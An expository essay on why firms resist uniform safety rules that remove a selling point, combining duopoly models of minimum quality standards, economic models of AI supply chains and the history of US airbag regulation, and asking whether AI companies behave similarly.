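# Why firms resist uniform safety rules that remove a selling point, and whether AI companies do the same

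## What a uniform safety rule takes away from a seller

A uniform safety rule applies to every seller of a product. Governments write most such rules, though an industry can also bind itself by agreement. Firms often fight these rules, partly because safety costs money. But a rule that makes rival products more alike can also remove a difference that buyers pay one seller extra for, and that seller may oppose the rule even if meeting it would cost almost nothing. The same reasoning may apply to AI companies, which compete partly on how their models behave, since some safety proposals would make the models behave more alike.

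### Differences that buyers pay for

Product differentiation is any difference between rival products that lets a seller charge more or keep customers. If two products are identical, a buyer has no reason to pay more for one, so each firm undercuts the other until the price is close to what the product costs to make. Firms differentiate their products to avoid this price competition. Barigozzi and Ma (2018) call this idea "a basic principle in industrial organization", the branch of economics that studies how firms compete.

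Economists call a difference between products vertical if all buyers rank it the same way. If two cars cost the same, for example, everyone would take the one with better crash protection. Buyers still vary in how much extra they will pay for quality, which is why both Lexus and Toyota find customers, an example from *Vertical Differentiation* (Dunaway, 2017). A difference is horizontal if buyers' tastes differ, as with firm and soft mattresses, which both sell at the same price. According to the reference entry *Horizontal Product Differentiation*, a firm in such a market loses only some of its customers when it raises its price, so it has some power over what it charges.

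A selling point is an attribute that a firm uses to attract buyers or charge a higher price. Safety can be a selling point, and so can a feature that makes a product more dangerous, such as a motorcycle's speed, if buyers like it.

### Four kinds of rule

A minimum standard sets the lowest permitted level of safety and lets firms exceed it. Bicycle helmets sold in the United States must keep the shock to a test head at or below 300 times the force of gravity when the helmet drops onto an anvil. A firm with a better helmet may still sell it as better. The rule is also a performance standard, which means it sets the required result and lets firms choose how to achieve it.

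A cap sets the highest permitted level of something hazardous. In the European Union, for example, the motor of an ordinary electric bicycle must stop helping the rider at 25 kilometres per hour. A maker may set the cut-off lower, but it cannot offer more speed than its rivals.

A uniform design rule requires every seller to use the same design, label, interface or programme. Most household appliances in Britain must come with the same fused three-pin plug, so buyers there don't choose a toaster for its plug.

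A disclosure or rating rule requires the seller to publish a fact or a grade about the product, but doesn't require the product to change. Car tyres in the European Union, for example, carry a label that grades their grip on wet roads from A to E.

How much of a selling point a safety rule removes depends on the kind of rule. A uniform design rule removes the difference between sellers completely. A minimum standard raises the least safe products, so the safest seller keeps only its lead over the minimum, and has no lead if the minimum matches the best product on the market. A cap on something hazardous hurts the firm that sold the most of it. A rating leaves the difference in place and makes it easier to see, which should please a firm with an A and worry one whose tyres are less safe than buyers believe. The claim that an industry "opposes safety regulation" is therefore hard to interpret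 without knowing which kind of rule it opposes.

### Why an AI model's behaviour can be a selling point

Model behaviour includes what an AI model refuses, how it speaks, how it treats minors and what it does unasked. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a rulebook for its models called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a small set of hard rules applies whatever the customer wants. For example, the model should not help a user make a bomb. Users and business customers can override a larger set of defaults on matters such as tone and format.

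Two models can be equally capable and still appeal to different people. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists style, initiative, caution and willingness to make assumptions among the traits that keep models with similar test scores from being perfect substitutes. Some such differences are vertical, since hardly anyone wants a model that invents facts when asked for them. Many are horizontal, meaning that buyers disagree about which version is better. Dolan (2026), in *How giving AI a personality changes the way consumers buy*, reported on a study in which consumers generally preferred AI products that acted as servants, while highly motivated people sought out AI that challenged them. Buyers probably also differ over how often a model should refuse requests. A model that rarely refuses may suit a novelist but alarm a school. In *Sharing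 the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI presented looser limits as a benefit to users, promising freedom to explore and create "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm.

Some evidence suggests that buyers act on differences other than measured ability. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of language models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), against $1.25 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also scored lower on a coding test with its extended reasoning switched off, 60.4% against 72.9%. Demand for it nevertheless remained substantial. When it came out, use of the previous Claude Sonnet fell, while use of the rival models that Fradkin compared showed no obvious change. Fradkin concluded that models differ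 in features that buyers value differently, as well as in overall quality. The data come from early 2025 and don't show whether customers stayed for the model's behaviour, for the brand or because their coding tools worked better with it.

Behaviour may also become more important in distinguishing models. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) compared eighteen models and found that they were becoming similar in core reasoning but still differed in how they dealt with users. A trait that attracts users can also be hazardous. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, note that millions of people now use models with warm, friendly personas. They trained five models to give warmer answers, and error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. If warmth wins customers, a rule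 against its side effects would directly affect a selling point.

A model behaviour standard is a rule or agreement that requires the same behaviour from different companies' models. It could take any of the four forms. A law might require every model to refuse a minimum set of requests, limit how much a model may spend without approval, prescribe the exact message that a suicidal user sees, or make companies publish their test results.

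### The argument in four premises

The argument that a firm will resist a rule because the rule removes a selling point runs as follows.

1. The attribute that the rule touches earns the firm money, because buyers pay for more safety or for less of it.
2. The rule would make rivals alike in that attribute.
3. Nothing the rule brings, such as wider demand, protection from lawsuits or burdens on rivals, makes up the loss.
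4. The firm can influence the rule.

If all four premises hold, the firm resists, which here means it spends money or effort to block, delay, weaken or narrow the rule. Each premise is a factual claim about one firm and one rule and can easily be false.

Premise 1 requires that buyers notice the attribute and care about it. Often they do neither, and they may begin to care only years after the technology is ready, as happened with airbags. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that AI customers struggle to judge how safe a system is and may put features and performance first. If they don't pay more for a safer system, a uniform rule has no premium to take away from its seller. The other half of the premise can still hold, because a user who cannot assess a model's safety can tell at once when it refuses a request.

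Some buyers accept less safety to save money, while others want a feature that makes the product less safe. Someone who buys a cheap helmet would happily take thicker foam at the same price, but someone who buys a fast electric bicycle wants the speed itself. The maker of the cheap helmet still has more to lose from a minimum standard than the cost of the foam, because the standard makes its helmet more like the expensive ones, which increases price competition. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, found in a model of two competing firms that such a standard raises quality and lowers prices, and that industry profits fall because the gap in quality shrinks.

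Premise 2 depends on what rivals already do. A rule that only requires what most firms already do takes very little from any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures. A law requiring only those measures would not make the developers much more alike. The premise is also weaker if the firm has other selling points, such as weight for a helmet maker.

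Premise 3 probably fails in the most interesting ways. A rule may reassure buyers who had avoided the product, or give a firm that complies a defence in court. It may also burden competitors more than the firm itself, so that supporting the rule becomes a way of raising rivals' costs. For some firms, safety was never a selling point and has been a handicap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind companies that put speed first. A company in that position has a reason to want the rule, since its rivals would have to bear the same burden. Two equally careful firms could therefore take opposite sides, depending on whether their customers reward the care.

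As for premise 4, firms lobby legislators, sue regulators and sit on the committees that draft technical standards. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant said that the AI race adds to large providers' lobbying for deregulation or their creation of de facto standards. That is one person's opinion, but few people doubt that large technology companies have access to lawmakers. A firm that alone holds a selling point has good reason to use that access and pay for the campaign itself, because it keeps the whole benefit of defeating the rule. When a rule costs every firm a little, each would prefer that another firm pay for the campaign.

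If this argument is right, the firm with the selling point will object to the rule, while rivals without that selling point will be indifferent or quietly support the rule.

### Other motives that look the same

A firm that fights a safety rule may have no selling point at stake, since at least three other motives lead firms to write the same letters to regulators.

One loss is the cost of compliance, which includes the parts, tests, staff and delay that the rule requires. AI companies base much of their public case against regulation on this cost. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Google's complaint that policymakers have focused on risks, "often ignoring the costs that misguided regulation can have on innovation". Cost alone can give firms a reason to resist a rule. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that supplies several competing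 firms, which care about safety because accidents cost them money. The model fixes how similar the firms' products look to buyers, so no rule can erase a difference between them. A minimum safety level still raises investment in safety, and a strict one still cuts profits.

Firms also resist safety rules because they fear liability or precedent. If a firm accepts that new products need a guard, people injured by the old product will ask in court why that product had none. A rule for one state or product may also become the template for the next.

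Finally, managers may dislike outside control. OpenAI drafts the Model Spec, approves changes internally and revises the text as it learns from use. A company that works this way could object to a law containing the same text, because the company could no longer change it.

Firms' conduct is better evidence of which of these motives they have than their public statements are. A firm can respectably object in public that a rule will cost too much, but not that it will make competitors as good as the firm is.

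| Motive | Which firms object | Amendments they ask for | Advertising once the rule is in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost selling point | Those that win buyers with the attribute; rivals without it stay quiet or approve | Room to remain different: a rating or a low minimum instead of one design, an exemption for their own version | The attribute disappears from the advertisements, or they stress whatever lead the rule still allows |
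| Compliance cost | Those furthest from meeting the rule, and small firms with few sales over which to spread the cost | Later deadlines, cheaper tests, exemptions for small firms, subsidies | Little change, since they were not advertising the attribute before |
| Liability or precedent | Those with many older products in use, with lawsuits pending, or with business in places that might copy the rule | Protection in court for firms that comply, no effect on older products, an expiry date | Caution about calling the new product safer than the old one |
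| Dislike of outside control | Firms in general, including those that already comply | A voluntary code, self-certification, a standard that the industry writes | The attribute stays, and the firm presents it as its own choice |

Comparing leaders with laggards is the most useful way to tell whether firms object to a rule because of its cost or because it removes a selling point. Under a minimum standard, the firm with the safest product has the lowest compliance costs and the biggest lead to lose, so if it objects while the laggards accept the rule, cost is a poor explanation. This test doesn't work for a cap, such as a speed limit on electric bicycles. The maker of the fastest bicycle has both the most redesigning to do and the most valuable selling point, and either motive would make it the loudest objector. The cost of compliance is more helpful in that case. If the maker could meet the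 cap with a software change and fights it anyway, it is presumably trying to keep speed as a selling point.

Advertising alone is weaker evidence, because any firm might stop promoting a feature that all its competitors now have, whether or not it had opposed the rule. It can also be hard to tell which firms object, because much lobbying goes through trade associations, which send one letter for members who may disagree. Submissions and draft amendments from individual companies are better evidence where they exist.

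## How a minimum standard changes prices and profits

A minimum standard can reduce a firm's profits even if its product is already safer than the law requires, because the standard narrows the firm's lead over less safe rivals. Economists have calculated this effect on profits in models where two firms first choose the quality of their products and then set prices.

### Why rivals choose different qualities

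*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models a market in which firms decide whether to enter, then choose the quality of their product, and finally set prices after seeing each other's quality. Firms set prices last because they can change a price at will, but changing a product means altering the factory. All buyers prefer higher quality, but richer ones will pay more for it. In the model, production costs nothing, and firms can raise quality up to a fixed maximum at no cost.

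If two firms choose the same quality, the price falls to zero. If their qualities differ, the firm with the better product sells to richer buyers, the other sells to poorer ones, and both make a profit. Shaked and Sutton proved that when the better product improves, both firms earn more, even though only one changed its product. The wider gap weakens price competition, and the lower-quality firm gains more from this than it loses from any customers who switch. In equilibrium, one firm therefore makes the best possible product and the other chooses to make a worse one, even though the best would cost no more to make.

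This holds for two firms. The richest buyer in the model has two to four times the income of the poorest, so the market can support only two products. If a third firm entered, competition would push firms to the top quality and none would make a profit, so the third firm stays out. A minimum standard can similarly reduce profits with only two firms, because it forces the worse product closer in quality to the better one.

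### A worked example

Suppose each buyer has a taste for safety, t, and that tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A buyer gets t times the product's quality, minus its price, and buys at most one unit. Production is free. The safer firm, the leader, sells quality H at price P, and the less safe firm, the laggard, sells quality L at price p. The leader could be a carmaker that sells airbags while most of its rivals don't, as Mercedes-Benz did in the 1980s.

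A buyer is indifferent between the two products if tH − P = tL − p, which gives t = (P − p)/(H − L). Everyone with a stronger taste for safety buys from the leader. A buyer is indifferent between the laggard's product and nothing if t = p/L, and people with a weaker taste than that stay out of the market. The two firms therefore sell these quantities:

- Leader: 1 − (P − p)/(H − L)
- Laggard: (P − p)/(H − L) − p/L

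Each firm picks the price that maximises price times quantity, taking the other's price as given. For the leader, that price is P = (H − L + p)/2. For the laggard it is p = PL/(2H). Solving the two equations together gives:

- P = 2H(H − L)/(4H − L)
- p = L(H − L)/(4H − L)

Both prices contain the factor H − L, so both fall to zero as the quality gap closes. At these prices the leader sells 2H/(4H − L) units and the laggard sells half as many. Multiplying price by quantity gives profits of 4H²(H − L)/(4H − L)² for the leader and HL(H − L)/(4H − L)² for the laggard.

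If the highest possible quality is 1, the leader chooses 1. The laggard could match it for free, but would then earn nothing. Lutz (2005) showed in *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation* that, with the same demand and prices, the laggard's revenue rises with its own quality only up to four-sevenths of the leader's. The laggard therefore chooses a quality of about 0.571. The table compares this outcome with a minimum of 0.8 and a minimum equal to the best product's quality.

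| | No rule | Minimum of 0.8 | Minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's price | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Laggard's price | 0.071 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Share of people who buy | 87.5% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Leader's profit | 0.146 | 0.078 | 0 |
| Laggard's profit | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Buyers' total gain, after paying | 0.292 | 0.391 | 0.5 |

The leader already exceeds the minimum of 0.8, and neither firm spends anything to comply. Even so, the leader loses about 46% of its profit and the laggard loses 25%. More people buy, and buyers gain more in total than the two firms lose.

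In absolute terms, the leader loses about thirteen times as much as the laggard, so it would pay far more to defeat the rule. But the laggard also loses, like the maker of cheap helmets, so rivals without the selling point may not stay quiet.

The example is simplified in several ways, some of which change the result. Safety is free in the example, though it usually costs money. The leader is already at the highest possible quality, so it can't respond by improving. There are only two firms, with no brand loyalty and no other differences between their products. Buyers can see exactly how safe each product is, and only the buyer can be hurt.

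### When the leader can respond

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, modeled two firms for which higher quality requires a larger up-front expense, regardless of how many units they sell. With this expense, neither firm chooses the highest possible quality. When the lower-quality firm improves to meet the standard, price competition intensifies, and the higher-quality firm raises its own quality to set its product apart. It can't restore the old gap, however, and prices fall relative to quality. All consumers gain, more of them buy, and even those who would have bought a product above the minimum anyway get a better one. Ronnen argued that the case for a standard is even stronger for safety products, because they also benefit people other than the buyer.

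In Lutz's version, the leader's response may do little to protect its profit. The up-front cost equals the square of the quality, and without a rule two equally efficient firms choose qualities of about 0.127 and 0.024. If the law sets a minimum of 0.030, about a quarter above the laggard's choice, the leader's best response under Lutz's formulas is to raise its quality by less than 1%. Its profit still falls by about 8%, and the laggard's by about 6%. The laggard's price rises from 0.0051 to 0.0061, but its price per unit of quality falls.

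In Ronnen's model, the laggard can gain from a mild standard, as Garella (2003) noted in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* when summarising the theorems. Without the rule, the laggard already offers the quality that is most profitable for it, so a very small forced increase barely lowers its profit. The leader then raises its own quality a little, and the laggard benefits from having a more distant rival. Under Lutz's cost assumptions, this gain is tiny and disappears once the minimum is 1% above the quality the laggard had chosen. A laggard might support such a standard but has no reason to campaign hard for it.

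A quality leader can go out of business even if it already exceeds the minimum. Lutz considered a foreign firm that makes a better product than its domestic rival but has 50% higher costs of quality. The foreign firm's quality is 0.085, and the domestic government sets a minimum of about half that, 0.043. The domestic firm can no longer make a profit as the cheaper alternative, so it raises its quality to 0.125. The foreign firm then can't make a profit at any quality the law allows, and the domestic firm earns about 23 times what it did before. Lutz constructed this case to show what is possible, and the result depends on the cost difference. If the foreign firm had the lower costs, the same minimum would drive out the domestic firm.

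So far the regulator has moved first, but firms often act while a rule is still under discussion. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell modelled this case in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (2000). If the leader can commit to a quality before the regulator sets the minimum, the regulator chooses a weaker standard, and society is worse off than if the regulator had moved first. One plausible reason is that a firm with a fixed design can no longer respond to a strict minimum by improving, so a strict standard achieves less. Lutz and colleagues concluded that corporate self-regulation may do less good than it appears to, and that long delays between passing a law and applying it are dangerous. A company that publishes its own high safety standard early may therefore weaken the law that follows, even while it looks like the most responsible firm.

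This tactic could also backfire. Puller (2006) pointed out that whether a firm wants to influence a standard depends on two opposing effects. If the firm shows that a safer design is feasible, the regulator may tighten the rule for everyone, including that firm, but the tighter rule may burden its rivals more.

### Markets in which the result changes

In the models above, firms compete by setting prices, which makes similar products very unprofitable. In some industries it is more realistic to assume that firms choose how much to produce and the market then determines the price, which economists call Cournot competition. A carmaker that has built a factory for a certain number of cars competes roughly in this way. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that a mild minimum standard always reduces total welfare in such a market, the opposite of the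 usual result under price competition. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, extended the model to three firms. Average quality rose, but welfare still fell if all the firms were domestic.

The effect of a minimum standard depends heavily on how firms compete. If the buyers and the starting qualities of 1 and 4/7 stay the same but the firms choose quantities instead of prices, raising the laggard's quality to 0.8 reduces the leader's profit by 19% rather than 46%. The laggard's revenue rises by 61%, before subtracting the cost of the improvement, and slightly fewer people buy. Even identical firms make a profit when they compete in quantities, so the laggard doesn't need to differ from the leader, and only the cost of quality could have kept it from improving. Under these conditions, a laggard could well support the rule if the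 improvement is cheap.

In another version of the model, safety raises the cost of each unit, as when a car needs an extra part. Crampes and Hollander studied this case in 1995 and, according to Garella, found that a mild standard still raises both firms' quality and total welfare, but lowers the leader's profit. Buyers can lose if the leader responds by improving its product a good deal. This limits the extra price competition, and higher unit costs can then raise prices by more than the improvement is worth to buyers.

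The duopoly example also predicts that the safer firm sells twice as much as its rival, but many markets don't fit this pattern. Kuhn (2000), in *Low Quality Leadership in Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, observed that makers of the best cars, furniture and clothing usually do not have the largest market share, and that organic food had only about 2% of the German market at the time. Kuhn argues that people get most of the benefit of such products whatever their quality. A car takes its owner to work whether or not it has the best brakes. If buyers care little about extra quality, and better products cost more per unit to make, the lower-quality firm overtakes its rival first in sales and then in profit.

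A minimum standard hurts both firms in that situation. The leader faces a closer rival, as before. The laggard earns a smaller margin on each sale and loses its poorest customers because its price rises. Total welfare falls, and buyers also lose if they care little enough about quality. Kuhn (2007), in *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly*, confirmed that a standard lowers welfare under the conditions that lead to low-quality dominance and raises it under those that favour the better firm. This measure of welfare leaves out harm to third parties and buyers' ignorance, and Kuhn warned against rejecting a standard on this ground alone. The model still helps predict who will object. When buyers care little about safety, the cheap firm may be the largest in the industry and have the most money to spend on opposing a rule.

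Brand loyalty also affects the outcome. In Garella's own model, products differ both in safety and in features that are a matter of taste, such as design. Buyers who like a brand will pay more for it even if a rival is equally safe, so prices stay above cost when qualities are the same. In this model, the leader responds to a minimum standard by lowering its quality. Higher quality lets the leader raise its price and win some customers from the other brand. Once the other brand has improved, though, the leader has fewer customers to pay the higher price and a smaller margin on each sale it wins, so it gains less from further quality. Average quality may fall as a result. The leader's profit also falls, while the laggard may gain if the minimum is not far above its original quality. AI models differ in style as well as ability, so their market is probably closer to this one than to the simple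 duopoly.

Garella also considered buyers who can't judge quality directly. Even a minimum below what both firms already provide can then change the market. Buyers who don't know how good a new firm's product is at least know that it meets the minimum, so they will pay more for it, and the established firm loses some of the advantage of having a known product. A company with a reputation for safety could therefore have reason to oppose a rule that no firm currently breaks.

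The leader loses profit in nearly all of these models where the sources report its profit separately, although the size of the loss varies a lot. The exception is the version of Lutz's case where the leader has lower costs than its only rival, because the minimum then drives that rival out. The effect on the laggard is much less certain. None of the models includes lawsuits or buyers who avoided the whole industry out of fear, and a rule that dealt with either could leave the leader better off.

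### Safety rules in an AI supply chain

AI introduces a complication, because one company often trains a general-purpose model and another turns it into an application, such as a medical screening tool. A minimum standard could apply to either company or to both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled one model developer and one app builder. Events happen in this order:

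1. The government announces minimum safety levels for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to some level of safety.
4. The app builder either adds more safety or leaves it as it is.

In the simplest version of the model, revenue equals the final level of safety, so customers pay for safety by assumption. The developer's cost is the square of the safety it provides, and the app builder's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split revenue equally and there is no rule, each company contributes 0.25, for a final level of 0.5, and earns 0.1875.

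If the law requires only the app builder to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the app builder must reach 0.49 anyway and can still make a small profit by doing so. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the app builder's falls to about 0.005. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the law. If the equal split stays fixed, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and the lowest reduces safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that for every split in which both companies get a share, some weak rule of this kind reduces safety. They also found the same effect when they simulated 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

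Rules on both companies can do much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the app builder must reach 1, final safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, a third more than without regulation. If the companies agreed to these levels voluntarily, the app builder would earn more by breaking the agreement once the developer had invested, because each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue it brings in. The law makes both commitments binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms openly call for regulation.

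Tsoy reached a more reassuring conclusion about weak rules, studying a market with one AI provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider first invests in safety and then bargains with each firm over the fee for using its model. The firms can then add their own safety training before deciding how much to produce. Each further investment in safety prevents fewer accidents than the last. A minimum for the finished product changes nothing if the firms would have exceeded it anyway. A minimum above the level they would have chosen increases total safety and never causes the provider to invest less. A minimum for the provider's model also never reduces total safety.

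In Tsoy's analysis, moderate rules can raise the industry's total profit. The provider's work benefits every firm that uses the provider's model, but the fees return only part of that benefit to the provider, so it invests too little from the industry's point of view. Strict rules cut profits and may lead firms to give up the model or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy left out catastrophic risks and assumed identical firms and perfect enforcement.

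The backfiring result doesn't appear in Tsoy's model. Tsoy attributed this to the earlier paper's quadratic costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain is probably the most important difference. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the companies fix the revenue split before the developer decides how much to invest. If the developer does less and the law forces the app builder to do more, the developer keeps the same share of the revenue and saves the cost. In Tsoy's model, the fee is set after the investment, so a provider that leaves more safety work to its customers has a less valuable model to sell, and they will pay less for it.

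In the model of Laufer and colleagues with quadratic costs, a minimum below the unregulated level gives the developer a reason to invest less in safety. Changing only the timing of the negotiation is enough to remove this effect. If the companies negotiated a lump-sum fee after the developer had invested, a developer that cut its safety work would receive a lower fee, because the app builder would have more to do before it could sell anything.

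Neither model has two developers competing for customers by offering safer AI, and Tsoy fixes how similar the firms' products are. The safer firm's loss in the duopoly example therefore can't occur in either model.

Both orders of events probably occur in the AI industry. A software company that pays a published price per token for a finished model is closer to Tsoy's case, although it may have little room to bargain. A company that signs a revenue-sharing agreement before the next model exists is closer to the case in which a weak rule on applications backfires.

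## When buyers do not pay for safety, and when they begin to

American carmakers long believed that their customers wouldn't pay for safety. If they were right, safety was not a selling point that a rule could remove. Yet most of them spent about two decades resisting a rule that would have led to airbags in every car. Either buyers valued airbags more than the carmakers admitted, or the carmakers had other reasons to resist.

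### What Ford's 1956 campaign showed

Ford built the advertising for its 1956 models around safety. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation, reports that the cars came with improved steering wheels and door latches, and that buyers could pay extra for seat belts and padded dashboards. Ford's survey found that 60% of the public had heard and understood the message. But Chevrolet far outsold Ford early in the model year. Ford quietly switched to other themes, and many people in the industry concluded that "safety does not sell".

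Ford's total sales are weak evidence about the effect of its safety campaign, because Fords and Chevrolets differed in styling and engines as well as in advertising. Sales of the optional seat belts are a more direct measure, and demand for them far exceeded Ford's plans. Some Ford executives thought the company would have sold even fewer cars without the campaign.

The belief that safety does not sell still influenced policy. In 1966, when Congress was preparing the first federal law on car safety standards, a Senate committee said it could not judge whether the belief was true, but that it had plainly led the industry to neglect safety engineering. The committee also thought buyers could not compare the safety of rival models, which is plausible, since the government did not yet publish crash ratings. In 1970 Douglas Toms, who ran what became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration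 (NHTSA), opposed trying out airbags as optional equipment. Ford's experience made him fear that the public wouldn't buy them.

### General Motors tries to sell airbags

An airbag has about 40 milliseconds to inflate between the start of a crash and the moment the occupant hits the inside of the car. Ford was working on airbags by 1957 and later developed them with the supplier Eaton, Yale and Towne. General Motors (GM) worked on airbags for every seat, with strong support from its president, Edward Cole.

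Regulators liked airbags because most people didn't wear seat belts. In November 1970 NHTSA issued a rule requiring "passive restraints", which protect people without any action on their part. The rule was officially a performance standard that limited the forces on a test dummy when a car hit a wall at 30 miles per hour, but nearly everyone treated it as an airbag rule.

GM objected to the early versions of the airbag rule less than its rivals did. In 1970 it proposed a timetable that would have made airbags standard in all its cars by the 1975 model year. Ford, Chrysler and American Motors asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule, but GM did not. Since GM had the most advanced airbag technology, this pattern suggests that carmakers resisted because of the cost of compliance rather than the threat to a selling point.

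The court ruled in December 1972 that NHTSA could require technology still under development. It also found that the agency had not specified the test dummy precisely enough, so the rule could not take effect until NHTSA fixed the specification.

GM offered airbags as an option on some large Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles. It could make 100,000 a year but sold only 10,243 over the 1974 to 1976 model years. GM said it lost $250 on each one, and it stopped offering them after the 1976 models.

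Price was part of the reason few buyers chose airbags. In 1975 GM surveyed 475 buyers of full-size Oldsmobiles. More than half thought airbags in all cars would be beneficial, but only 3% had bought one. Just 1% had a great deal of interest in buying an airbag for $300, compared with about a third at $100. GM could have lowered the cost by making more airbags, but it couldn't sell more at the existing price. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) found that airbag costs fell sharply once production increased.

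GM also sold its airbags badly. In 1976, dealers discouraged a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried to buy a car with one, and other buyers had similar experiences. GM's president, E. M. Estes, admitted in 1979 that the company "didn't really push" airbags. Consultants who later studied the episode for NHTSA blamed the dealers and buyers' worries, which GM's market research had missed, but found no lack of commitment at GM itself. The oil crisis also hurt airbag sales, because GM offered airbags only on large cars and sales of those had collapsed.

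Survey results depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Chrysler gave 270 couples a sheet that listed many disadvantages of airbags and few of seat belts, and 84% preferred belts. In GM's 1971 study, people watched films of airbags and automatic belts in action, and about half preferred airbags. GM did not publish that result until much later. The weak sales of the 1970s therefore show that few people would seek out an unfamiliar option and pay several hundred dollars for it, but not how many would have chosen a car that already had an airbag over a similar car without one.

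### How carmakers delayed the rule

In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, then president of the Ford Motor Company, met President Nixon and complained about the cost of safety rules, especially airbags. Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon told him to order the Secretary of Transportation to stop the airbag regulations. After negotiations with the carmakers, the government postponed the requirement by two years, to the 1976 models. Another aide told Nixon that the companies would publicly say they wanted a later date but had privately called the new rule "entirely acceptable".

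Until then, carmakers could install an ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. In a survey of city drivers, 44% of those with an interlock wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8% of those whose cars had only a warning buzzer and light. But the device was so unpopular that in 1974 Congress banned rules requiring it. Congress also gave itself 60 days to reject any future rule that required a restraint other than seat belts.

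By 1975 GM had joined the opposition to the passive-restraint rule, and no carmaker supported it. GM predicted that airbags costing $218 each would reduce new-car sales by 5% and eliminate more than 100,000 jobs. Most companies wanted laws requiring people to wear seat belts instead. The Department of Transportation estimated in 1976 that 70% belt use would prevent 11,500 deaths a year, almost as many as the 12,100 it expected from front-seat airbags combined with existing lap belt use. Belt laws also suited the carmakers, because their cars already had belts and drivers would bear the burden of the law.

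William Coleman, the Secretary of Transportation, concluded in December 1976 that airbags worked and could be affordable, but he declined to require them because he thought most Americans would reject them. Instead he persuaded several companies to sell a limited number of cars with passive restraints. His successor, Brock Adams, abandoned that plan and issued a new rule in 1977 that would apply to large cars from September 1981 and to all cars by September 1983.

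Edward Cole, who had retired from GM, wrote in early 1977 that passive restraints would make no progress unless the government made them mandatory. When NHTSA asked him to testify, he was reluctant and explained that "the boys were really pressuring me". He did testify, but said the industry needed six more years.

The Reagan administration rescinded the rule in October 1981. By then carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic seat belts, which were cheaper than airbags. As Roos (2020) explains in *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire*, people worried that these belts would trap them in a burning car, so carmakers added a latch that let owners disconnect them. NHTSA then argued that so many owners might disconnect the belts that the rule would achieve little. GM had made a similar argument for scrapping the rule.

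Insurance companies sued, and in the State Farm case (1983) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily in abandoning the rule. The Court said that if people were likely to disconnect automatic belts, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags first. It described the industry's earlier campaign as "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

While that case was in progress, Senator John Danforth proposed using taxes to make airbags worth selling. The Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Credits for Installation of Airbags in Automobiles* (1982) describes his bill, which would have paid a carmaker $300 for each American-made car with an airbag and charged it $300 for each car without one. Installing an airbag would therefore have been worth $600 to the carmaker, well above Ford's 1977 cost estimate of $235, even after inflation. Congress did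 not pass the bill.

In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, issued another passive-restraint rule. It applied to a growing share of cars from the 1987 model year and to all cars from the 1990 model year. But it would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population adopted suitable seat belt laws by April 1989, so carmakers could escape the rule by getting those laws passed.

Roos reports that senior executives from GM and Chrysler lobbied state legislators directly, and that one Illinois lawmaker hadn't seen such heavy lobbying for a bill in a long time. Many states did pass belt laws, beginning with New York, but too many failed to meet Dole's conditions, for example because the fines were too low. As a result, the rule that carmakers had hoped to avoid took effect alongside the belt laws.

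### How the airbag became a selling point

Dole's rule did not immediately make airbags popular. Ford offered a driver's airbag for $815 on two compact cars, the Ford Tempo and the Mercury Topaz. By February 1987 it had sold only 455 Tempos and 294 Topazes with the option. Ford later reduced the price to $295. Mercedes-Benz, meanwhile, sold out of its cars with airbags. The $815 was roughly a tenth of the price of a Tempo but would have been a much smaller share of the price of a Mercedes.

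Airbags spread to cheaper cars partly because, while the rule was being phased in, a car with a driver's airbag counted as fully compliant even if the front passenger had only an ordinary belt. NHTSA later extended this allowance to 1993, at Ford's request. A driver's airbag fits inside the steering wheel and protects someone whose position is fairly predictable. Passenger airbags have to be larger and protect anyone from a tall adult to a small child, so postponing them removed much of the difficulty.

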